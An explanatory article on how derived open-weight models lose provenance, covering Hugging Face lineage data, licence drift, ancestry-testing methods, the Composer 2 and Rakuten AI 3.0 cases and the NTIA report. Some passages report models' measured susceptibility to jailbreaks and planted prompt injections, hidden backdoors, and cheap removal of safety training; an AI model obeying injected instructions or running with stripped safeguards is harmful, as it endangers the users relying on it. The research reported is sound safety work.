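# Lost provenance in fine-tuned, merged and quantized open-weight models

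## How derived models lose the record of their origin

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight artificial intelligence model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers seldom train such a model from scratch because it is far cheaper to modify the weights of an existing one. Many then publish the result, which others can download and modify again. The model a developer starts from is called the base model, or parent, and the modified version is called a derived model.

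Much of this exchange takes place on Hugging Face, a company that hosts the largest public repository of models. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The company published its autumn survey, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. According to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), more than 170,000 models derive from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

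Provenance is the record of where a model came from, who changed it and how. Lineage is the part of that record that links a model to its parents, their parents and so on. Both exist only if a publisher writes them down. When the record is missing, people tend to confuse three questions: what the model descends from, what later developers changed, and who is responsible for the harm it does. Answering the first does not answer the others. For example, a user may know for certain that a model comes from Qwen and still not know what a later developer trained it to do.

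### What each operation does to the numbers

A language model is stored as a set of large tables of numbers. It converts text to numbers, combines them with the tables through multiplication and addition, and predicts the next piece of text. Four operations account for most derived models, and each treats the tables differently.

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. The training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, overwriting their old values. It repeats this many times. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, though usually not by much, because the base model was already good at most of what the new task requires.

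An adapter adds a small set of new weights to a base model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 needs only 65,536. A publisher who releases the adapter as a separate file practically has to name the base model, since the file is useless without it. But the publisher can also add the product to the base weights and release the sum, which has the same size and layout as the base model. The adapter then remains only as a mathematical regularity. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that the difference between the two models in each layer is a table whose rank is at most the adapter's. Detecting this requires the base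 model for comparison.

Merging combines two or more models by arithmetic, without new training data. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture. Merging needs little computing power, which may be why hobbyists do it so freely.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Publishers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit version takes about a quarter of the space but allows each weight only sixteen possible levels within its block. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby level, and two weights in the same block that land on the same level become indistinguishable.

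A toy model with three weights shows what happens to the history when these operations follow one another. The numbers are invented.

| Toy model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tune A | 0.54 | −1.02 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.48 | −0.96 | 0.31 |
| Merge (average of A and B) | 0.51 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| Quantized merge (steps of 0.05) | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

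If somebody publishes only the last row, nobody can recover A and B from it. Even the unrounded average would not be enough, because infinitely many pairs share it. For example, (0.50, −1.00, 0.30) and (0.52, −0.98, 0.26) have the same average as A and B. Adding any amount to one parent and subtracting it from the other leaves the average unchanged. Rounding then removes more information. The merge differed from the base model in all three weights, but the quantized merge differs in only one. If the third weight of the merge had been 0.27 instead of 0.28, it would have rounded to 0.25, and the published model would have been identical to the base, with no trace of the two rounds of fine-tuning or the merge.

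Yet the last row is still very close to the first. An unrelated model, trained from a different random start, might have weights such as (−0.31, 0.12, 0.88), about thirty times as far from the first row. A near match across three weights could be luck, but one across billions is much harder to explain by chance, and statistical ancestry tests rely on this. So although the operations destroy the record of the steps, the weights often remain similar enough to suggest a model's family. This similarity does not reveal the number of steps, their order, the training data or the people responsible.

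### The model card and its gaps

A weight file doesn't reliably record where a model came from. It is a list of tables with names and dimensions. Some formats leave room for a note about the file's origin, but anyone who has the file can edit the note. The upload log on Hugging Face starts when the publisher creates the page, so it misses earlier changes made on the publisher's own computer. A hash, a short code computed from a file, identifies an exact copy, but changing a single weight produces a different hash with no visible relation to the old one.

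The model card, the description page published with a model, contains free text and fields that software can read. One field names the base model, which is then called the declared parent. The publisher writes the card and can leave this field blank, copy another model's card or change what the card said before. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these fields for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used them to draw family trees. Only 67% of the models had a card. Within families nearly every model had one, but the child's card was on average about half as long as the parent's, and roughly 30% of derived models had cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

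*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University study for the software engineering conference ICSE, is the fullest check of whether declared parents are right. The researchers gathered the card data of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. They counted 540,838 derived models, of which 79% were fine-tunes (including adapters), 19% quantizations and 2% merges. Models with a declared link to another model, as parent or child, made up 31% of the models on the site and 88% of downloads.

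Those counts rest entirely on what publishers declared. To check how reliable the declarations are, the researchers randomly sampled 378 models from the most downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two researchers independently compared each model's card with the developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field, and a third settled disagreements. They reported precision, the share of declared parents that are correct, and recall, the share of truly derived models whose cards correctly declare the parent.

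Of the popular text models in the sample, 177 declared a parent and 5 of those declarations were wrong, a precision of 172 out of 177, or 97.2%. The other 201 declared none, but 79 of them were derived models, so recall was 172 out of 251, or 68.5%. About two in five models with a blank parent field therefore had a parent, which makes a blank field unreliable evidence of originality.

The true recall may be lower still, because the reviewers worked from documentation and expertise, not from the weights. If a publisher didn't mention a base model on the card or anywhere else, the reviewers could have mistaken the derived model for an original. The sample also contains only popular text models, so it does not represent the whole site. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that 85.6% of the site's models have had fewer than 200 downloads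 in their lifetime. The figures of Chen and colleagues describe models that people are likely to use, and are not a sound basis for estimating the number of unnamed parents among three million models.

Horwitz and colleagues found in 2024 that over 60% of Hugging Face models lacked information about their heritage, a figure that is still cited. The site was then about a third of its current size. Some models have no parent to declare, so the finding doesn't mean that 60% have a hidden one.

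Some publishers leave a field blank or fill it in wrongly to conceal a model's origin, but the examples in the Fudan study look more like carelessness or a form that lacked the right option. Google's gemma-2b-it had no link to the model Google fine-tuned to make it. Hugging Face offered publishers four kinds of relation (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization) but none for a model that had only been converted to another file format. One such conversion of a small Qwen model was labelled "fine-tune", which would lead readers to think its behaviour had changed.

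A correct declaration can also stop working later if the parent model is removed. Over 17 weekly snapshots in 2025, Chen and colleagues saw an average of 6,190 models a week disappear from the site. Only 127 of those were base models, but their removal left 528 other models a week untraceable to their source. Even a card that names the right parent may not show which version of it the publisher started from. About 8% of all models had received a substantive update after their first release, and only 0.1% used the card field that points to a newer version.

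These gaps add up because derivation spans many generations. The researchers assembled about a million chains of declared links, averaging six steps and reaching at most 40. More than half of the chains mixed different kinds of operation. One merged model listed 65 parents. If one publisher in the middle of a chain leaves the field blank, all later models in the chain appear to originate with that publisher.

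Missing provenance also distorts public statistics. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face downloads up to August 2025, describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the preceding year. For some analyses, the researchers traced declared parent models to credit each download to the original developer. Where the declared links ended, the credit stayed with the last known publisher and that publisher's country. For the most popular models, the researchers paid trained annotators to identify parent models by hand, because Hugging Face's data often did not list them.

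### Licences that change on the way down

A publisher can drop the parent model's licence as well as its name. A licence sets the terms on which others may use a model, and many licences bind anyone who distributes a modified version. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that they differed in 14.98%, or about 48,000.

The licence changes mostly ran in one direction. The researchers ordered the twenty most common licences so that as many changes as possible go from an earlier licence to a later one, and 84% of the changes fit that order. Google's Gemma terms come first, several versions of Meta's Llama licence follow closely, and the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are further down. The Gemma terms require anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on the agreement, and they forbid certain uses, including sexual chatbots. Publishers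 who replaced these terms most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. A company that reads only the derived model's card would conclude that it may do things the parent model's terms prohibit.

It is less certain how many of these changes broke the parent's terms. The full version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes the drift as departing from the upstream terms "at times", while the abstract of the version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which has the same title, uses "often in violation". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the count compares licence labels, and some label changes are lawful since a permissive licence lets others add their own terms. The Gemma cases are harder to defend. The comparison also covers only child models with a declared parent, so it misses any licence conflict where the parent's name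 is missing.

### What a derived model inherits

Users also have a practical reason to care about a model's parent, because weaknesses can pass down with the weights. Chen and colleagues tested this on 105 parent-child pairs of widely downloaded models. They measured how often each model made things up when summarising news articles (hallucination, 10,000 passages), gave in to requests for harmful content (jailbreaks, 520 cases) and obeyed instructions an attacker had planted in the text it was processing (prompt injection, 4,900 cases). Each rate runs from 0 to 1. For the 75 fine-tuned pairs, they subtracted the parent's rate from the child's, so a positive number means the child did worse.

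| Kind of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination, median change | Jailbreak, median change | Prompt injection, median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
| Adapters | 16 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

Adapters largely preserved the parent's profile, apart from some outliers on prompt injection, whereas full fine-tuning raised susceptibility to prompt injection across the board, by between 0.16 and 0.36. In their introduction the researchers conclude that full fine-tuning "amplifies risks", which is too broad for their results, because hallucination mostly fell and changes in the jailbreak rate ranged from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.36. Even the fall in hallucination needs some caution, because the formula printed in the paper counts faithful summaries, while the text treats a higher score as worse. Publishers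 also chose their own methods, data and base models, so the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning may partly reflect what people use each of them for.

The evidence on quantization is more limited, covering four base models, each in an 8-bit, a 4-bit and a 2-bit version. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions mostly stayed close to the original. At 2 bits, hallucination generally rose, most clearly in two small models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion weights. According to the paper's introduction, jailbreaks also rise at low precision, but in the detailed results jailbreak and injection rates often drop suddenly at 2 bits. Losing that much precision may simply make a model worse at following instructions, including an attacker's, so the drop does not necessarily mean the models became safer.

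Merged models were the least predictable. The eight that the researchers tested were rarely close to the average of their parents' risks, and tended to be about as risky as either the best parent or the worst. On hallucination, two merges came close to their better parent and another almost matched its worse one. Someone who knows only one parent of a merge can therefore predict very little about its risk.

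Users could test the model at hand instead of tracing its ancestors. For the three weaknesses measured here, this would be more reliable than guessing from the parent, but the practitioners whom Chen and colleagues interviewed said that it costs more than most users can afford. Tests also detect only the problems they were designed to detect. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may not show up in any standard benchmark. If somebody later discovers one in a base model, the people running its descendants need to know that the discovery concerns them.

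## Two products with unnamed base models, and how ancestry is tested

In March 2026 two companies released large models without naming the models they had started from. Outsiders worked out the likely base models within about a day, in both cases from a label left in the software.

### Composer 2

Cursor, an AI coding software company valued at about $29 billion, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming a base model in the announcement. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displays it and found the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in an outgoing request. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor had blocked this kind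 of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

Fynn's discovery was a strong hint but not proof, because an identifier is only a name that somebody typed. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the Kimi base within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been a mistake not to mention it. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor had kept quiet because its valuation depends on being a research company and because a Chinese base is politically sensitive, but that is the outlet's inference.

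Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to the web article *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Cursor replied that it complied through its hosting partner. Moonshot backed Cursor on 20 March in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), congratulating the company and saying that it used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, so Cursor may have been free to leave the name out. The statement didn't give the partnership's terms, so it is unclear whether the display rule ever applied.

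Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) has since identified the base model as Kimi K2.5. Cursor's research team chose it after testing how well candidate models knew programming, predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of a program's state. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time. The team trained it further on mostly code, then adjusted all the weights using reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

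That describes fairly well what Cursor changed, but not how much of Composer 2's behaviour still comes from Kimi. According to VentureBeat, Robinson put the base's share at about a quarter of the total computing effort, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) puts it at a quarter of the pretraining. Either way, the figure measures computing work rather than how much of Kimi remains in Composer 2.

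### Rakuten AI 3.0

Two days before Cursor's launch, the Japanese e-commerce group Rakuten published the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0 on Hugging Face. Rakuten (2026) presented it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme for developing generative AI in Japan had paid part of the training cost.

Rakuten acknowledged that it had built on other people's work. When it first announced the model in December, Rakuten (2025) wrote of "leveraging the best models from the open source community". In March, it dropped the word "models", writing "the best from the open-source community" in both the release statement and the Rakuten (2026) model card. Rakuten did not name a base model in any of the three texts.

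People who opened the model's files found the label "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file, the news site Coinlive reported. DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, or piece of text, and Rakuten's model card lists the same two numbers. The technology site KOCPC added that both models have 61 layers and the same internal width of 7,168. Rakuten's December description also matches DeepSeek V3's design, with three dense layers, eight specialised sub-networks ("experts") for each token and one expert that is always active.

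All of this concerns the model's architecture, meaning the number and size of its weight tables and how the software combines them, but not the numbers in the tables. DeepSeek published its design, so another company could build the same tables, fill them with random numbers and train from the beginning. Developers have done this with the architecture of Meta's LLaMA-2, as the tests below show.

Rakuten's model is still most likely descended from DeepSeek V3. Rakuten wrote in December that it had drawn on open models and fine-tuned the result on its own data, and training 671 billion parameters from scratch would have cost far more. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two models' weights, although both sets can be downloaded. The evidence is therefore limited to a label, matching dimensions and Rakuten's vague wording, whereas Cursor admitted what it had done.

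### Comparing the weights

The two products need different ancestry tests. If Rakuten had deleted the label, an investigator would still have the model's weights, but Composer 2 runs on servers, so an investigator would have only its answers.

When the weights of both models are available, the simplest test is to treat each table of weights as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity between the two models' corresponding lists. The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. But training can push unrelated models towards similar patterns. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) proposed a way to remove the shared pattern before comparing.

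Their method relies on a feature of most language models. The model processes text in a stack of blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Within a block, one table converts the input to an intermediate form and another converts it back. Multiplying the two tables gives a square table M with d rows and d columns. In trained models the diagonal of M, from top left to bottom right, tends to carry unusually large values of the same sign, whoever trained the model. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal:

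E = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, E, is particular to one training history. The test computes the cosine similarity between the E tables of matching blocks and averages it over all blocks.

An invented example with d = 2 shows why the subtraction matters. Each pair of brackets is one row of the table.

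| Toy model | M | E | Similarity to base, using M | Similarity to base, using E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (−3, 1), (0, −1) | (−1, 1), (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned version | (−3.1, 1.1), (0.1, −1.1) | (−1, 1.1), (0.1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated model | (−1.5, 1), (−1, −2.5) | (0.5, 1), (−1, −0.5) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The toy example overstates the problem. Among the small language models that Thakur and Khoury trained, the false similarity between unrelated models was only 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it.

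Those models had about 30 million parameters. The researchers made descendants by training them further, merging in adapters, quantizing them, and pruning them, which sets many weights to zero. They then scored 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs. The test separated the two groups perfectly, with related pairs scoring at least 0.855 and unrelated pairs at most 0.004. It did the same on 52 pairs of even smaller networks. Plain cosine similarity of the weights was also perfect on both sets, which suggests that ordinary cases are easy when an investigator has both models.

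Three of the unrelated pairs involved distillation, in which a new model starts from random weights and learns to imitate another model's outputs. These pairs scored about 0.002. The test detects inherited weights but not imitation, so it would not catch a developer who distilled a rival's model.

Thakur and Khoury also tested ten public models with the same dimensions as LLaMA-2's 7-billion-parameter version. Of the three documented descendants, Meta's chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99, while Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on code, scored 0.336. The other seven, including OpenLLaMA, Baichuan and Yi, came from independent training runs, and none scored above 0.0004. Because these seven share LLaMA-2's dimensions without descending from it, matching dimensions prove little in Rakuten's case.

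The method sets its threshold at the highest score reached by any independently trained model of the same architecture. With seven such models for comparison, an unrelated model could beat them all by chance up to one time in eight, so the large gap is more persuasive than the calculated error rate. Testing Rakuten AI 3.0 this way would require independent models with DeepSeek V3's dimensions, which few organisations can afford to train. Rakuten AI 3.0 is also nearly a hundred times larger than the models in the LLaMA-2 comparison.

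### Testing the answers

An investigator who can only put questions to a model can compare its answers with those of the suspected parent. This can lead to a false accusation, because models that learned from similar web pages give similar answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained models can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant.

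Their own test avoids the problem by using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle their data before training. A language model retains text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. Two developers may use the same pages, but they will shuffle them differently, so an independently trained model should not retain the pages that came late in another developer's run any better than the rest.

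1. The original developer draws a random sample of passages from its training data and notes when the model saw each one.
2. It measures how probable the suspect model finds each passage.
3. It subtracts the score that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. It ranks the passages by adjusted score and by position in training, and computes the correlation between the two rankings.
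5. It converts the correlation to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the suspect model had nothing to do with the training run.

Step 3 is optional, but it cuts the number of passages needed by about a factor of ten. The test needs many passages because the correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 when the researchers tested models on their own training data. For n passages and a small correlation r, the result is roughly r × √n standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 passages, a correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero, which could easily be chance. With a million passages, it is ten standard deviations from zero, far beyond what chance could produce.

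Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers have published their training data. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results came from small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning. The test also revealed a mistake in the documentation of a Pythia model that researchers often use to study training. The developers had documented removing duplicate texts from its training data, but the model's memorization matches the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

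Long further training, like Cursor's, weakens the signal but doesn't necessarily erase it. One OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the stage whose data order the researchers tested. They still obtained a p-value below 0.0001, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries, compared with 5 million for the ordinary OLMo fine-tunes. The test also worked when the suspect model returned only text, because they could roughly estimate the probabilities from its answers.

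The main obstacle is that the test requires the order of the training data. Moonshot could run the test on Composer 2, but an outsider would need Moonshot's records. Many developers keep such records private for commercial reasons or because they fear copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

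An outsider who has only the parent's public weights can look for shared mistakes instead. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), a University of Oxford paper unconnected with a web prototype of the same name, selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently answers wrongly with high confidence, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. It then counts how often the suspect model gives the same wrong answers. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the counts were much closer, at 32 and 21.

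Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 87.8% of the related pairs. Four older methods did far worse, mainly because the researchers queried parent and suspect in different formats, as often happens with commercial products. When both received plain text, one older method ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma (98.8% against 96.5%), but Stemma still caught more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate. The largest model in the benchmark had 14 billion parameters, so Stemma's accuracy on something like Composer 2 is unknown. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for an accusation.

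### Which model came first

A high similarity score shows that two models are related, but the score is the same whichever one is the parent. Two models with a common parent can also score high. Release dates often help identify the parent, as with DeepSeek V3 and Rakuten AI 3.0, but a company may publish a descendant before its parent or never publish the parent.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, identify which of two models is the parent by using a third model of the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent has only two weights, both 0, and fine-tuning produces child A at (1, 0) and child B at (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From A, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to B is (−1, 1). Their similarity is 0.71, because both include reversing A's fine-tuning.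 An investigator who doesn't know whether A or the other model is the parent can use B as the witness, calculate the similarity from each of the two models, and pick the one with the lower similarity as the parent.

Real models behave much like the toy example. Across 176 language models in 16 families, the average similarity was 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness and in 99.4% with every available witness. It tends to fail when the child has changed much less than the witness, or when both received similar training.

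Li and colleagues took the correct answers from public model cards and descriptions. Gaps in such records are what make these tests necessary, but Chen and colleagues found that the parents they do declare are usually right. A more serious limitation is that the investigator must already know that the models belong to one family and have at least one other member for comparison.

### Several parents and many suspects

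Merges are even harder to trace. Li and colleagues merged pairs of models that shared a base, and their method correctly placed the base before the merge about 96% of the time with one witness. It did not identify the two models that were merged. Thakur and Khoury's weight test can give a merge a partial score against each parent, but only if the investigator already suspects that parent and has its weights.

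Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test a pool of possible ancestors instead of just one. They give the same 100,000 unfinished sentences to the model under investigation and to every candidate, and compare the continuations. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it to a list of probable ancestors and repeat the test until no remaining candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both in 96% of trials and had 2.1 entries on average.

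This is a good result, but the ancestors in the main benchmark form chains, so the method has to find a parent and a grandparent. The benchmark does not show how well the method would find both parents of a merge. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues address the false matches that accumulate when a model is compared with many candidates in a large repository. If a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among 50 unrelated candidates is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Older methods that judge each pair separately produced longer lists of false ancestors as the pool grew. Qiu and colleagues' method judges the candidates together, which kept the lists short, although close relatives of the true parent still caused some errors. The method's statistical guarantee covers only the risk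 of missing a true ancestor, so the list may still include false ones.

A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can also alter the model to weaken the evidence, and no test described here has proved reliable against every such attempt. Even without deception, the tests all need the right parent, or at least its training records, for comparison. If the parent was never public, or has disappeared from Hugging Face along with every copy, a search may find nothing or turn up a surviving relative that looks like the source.

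## The 2024 NTIA report and responsibility for modified models

Even a conclusive test of a modified model's ancestry can't determine who should be responsible for harm the model causes. A 2024 US government study of open-weight models touched on this question but left most of it unanswered.

President Biden had ordered the study from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in an executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. NTIA is the part of the Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It had to consult the public, report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and recommend policy. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses, that performs well at tasks posing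 a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

In February 2024, NTIA published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which listed a "lack of clear accountability mechanisms" among the possible sources of harm. The agency received 332 comments and held two public events. It published its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

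### Marginal risk

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what exists without them. A risk counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are widely available than when the developer keeps them private.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
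3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Suppose somebody removes the safety training from an open model, and the modified model gives dangerous instructions that any search engine would also find. The instructions may do harm, but the model adds no marginal risk because it fails the second condition. The third condition exists because nobody can withdraw published weights, so a ban works only on models that are still private.

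This is a sensible way to decide whether to restrict the next release, but it doesn't help much with derived models already in circulation, because their harms fail the third condition no matter how serious they are. NTIA acknowledged that this condition matters mainly for policies that restrict weights. A record-keeping rule would not restrict weights, so the condition matters less for it.

### What NTIA wrote about tracing

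A developer who publishes weights cannot see what people do with them or take them back. Hugging Face can delete a model, but anyone who has downloaded it can still share it. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

People can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply. One paper that NTIA cited describes doing this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. NTIA wrote that such changes are "difficult to monitor, oversee, and control" unless the person who made them uploads the modified model publicly. Modified models can spread and do harm without the original developer's knowledge.

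The exception for public uploads is too generous. An upload shows that a model exists, but publishers often leave the field for the parent model blank, so a monitor who watched every upload to Hugging Face would still mistake many derived models for original work.

The report also contains the phrase "indiscriminate and untraceable distribution", in a passage about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not open models in general. NTIA attributed the argument to "some experts", citing a single 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, and added that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with these weapons than sources on the internet. NTIA itself used "untraceable" when discussing foreign military use, but said the marginal risk there was unknown.

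Tracing who holds copies of published weights is a different problem from tracing a model's ancestry. Nobody can list everyone who has a copy, and ancestry tests don't change that. But an investigator who has a particular model can often test what it was derived from.

OpenAI told NTIA that it had detected and disrupted state-affiliated hackers because they used its models through its servers. If the weights had been published, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have monitored them. Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* considered marking open weights for each use, which might help trace misused copies, but recommended against making this a default or a legal requirement.

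Hugging Face (2024) argued for better documentation, asking developers to keep information about their models up to date and to disclose weaknesses as they find them. It also encouraged organisations to keep an inventory of the open systems they use. It noted that a hosting site can attach warnings to a model, limit access to it or remove it, whereas people who share weights directly need another way to tell users about problems. An inventory would help an organisation respond to a warning about a base model, but only if it also records which models each system was derived from.

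### Monitoring without lineage records

NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government impose no restrictions for now, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for each risk, and act if a risk grew large enough. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

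The NTIA report recommends that the government encourage audits and disclosure to collect the evidence and, "if appropriate", compel them. The recommendation covers open and closed models, but the detailed text on compulsory audits is about "certain closed-weight foundation models", whose abilities indicate what open models will later be able to do. Such audits would reveal little about what a start-up or a hobbyist does to an open model after its release.

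The recommendations chapter proposes neither lineage records nor signed models. NTIA also said it was outside the report's scope to consider how regulation should apply along the chain from base developer to finished product, calling this "an area worth exploring". As a result, if the government found a dangerous flaw in a base model, the monitoring plan would give it no way to identify the products that contain that model.

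### The Stable Diffusion example

In one of the report's most definite findings of harm, NTIA concluded that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, was trained on data later found to include known images of child sexual abuse. NTIA reported that the model can produce such material directly and that apps have used fine-tuned versions of it.

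But Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of NTIA's cut-off of 10 billion, so a strict reading of the second condition for marginal risk would exclude it. NTIA acknowledged this, explaining that no open image generator was that large and that it was extrapolating from smaller ones. It also used the example to argue against restrictions, because a rule for large models would miss the smaller models that people use to make these images.

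The same objection applies to monitoring that covers only large models. NTIA partly answered it by advising the government to consider factors besides size, such as training data, the number of users and specific harmful uses. Training data is the most relevant factor here, because a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from weights shaped by the abusive images, whatever its new publisher adds.

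A lineage record would not have stopped people who set out to make such images, since they could leave it blank. It would have been more useful to an app company choosing a model, or to a hosting site looking for models derived from one whose training data was known to contain abuse material.

### Who might be responsible

NTIA came closest to assigning responsibility in its passage on discrimination. A developer may train a model to avoid biased answers, but others can remove that training and put the model into systems that affect people's rights, with "no means of monitoring their impact". A company that uses such a model commercially is subject to the same federal civil rights laws as one that uses a closed model.

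That gives a fairly clear answer for one party, the deployer (the business or agency that puts a model to use). In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model, a second company fine-tunes it without naming the parent, a hosting site distributes the result, and a bank uses it to help assess loan applications. A bank employee asks the model about an applicant, and the bank unfairly refuses the loan.

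| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Effect of leaving out the parent's name |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | It chose the original training data and published the weights | The applicant must first prove descent, then show that the fault was already in the base |
| Modifier | It added the fault or removed a safeguard | It looks like the original developer and may get the blame for inherited faults |
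| Hosting site | It kept distributing the model after a warning | It may not realise that a warning about the base concerns this model too |
| Deployer (the bank) | It chose the model and acted on the results | It still answers to the applicant, but has trouble checking for known faults or recovering its costs |
| User (the employee) | They made the request and relied on the answer | Little changes, because their own conduct is the issue |

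The bank can't escape civil rights law by claiming not to know the model's ancestry, and neither can people who publish abusive images escape the laws that apply to them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply regardless of which model produced the images.

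Whether the base developer should be liable is much more contested. The case for liability is that only the base developer can act before the weights are published, and publication is irreversible. Its choices affect every descendant model. It can also foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, because doing so costs little. A large company is also easier to find than an anonymous modifier, and better able to pay.

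However, the developer cannot see or control later changes. A company liable for every descendant of a model as widely adapted as Qwen would have a strong reason to stop publishing weights. The public would then lose benefits that NTIA credits to open models, including independent safety research and tests for bias. The modifier may also have caused the fault, since fine-tuning can make a model more vulnerable than its base.

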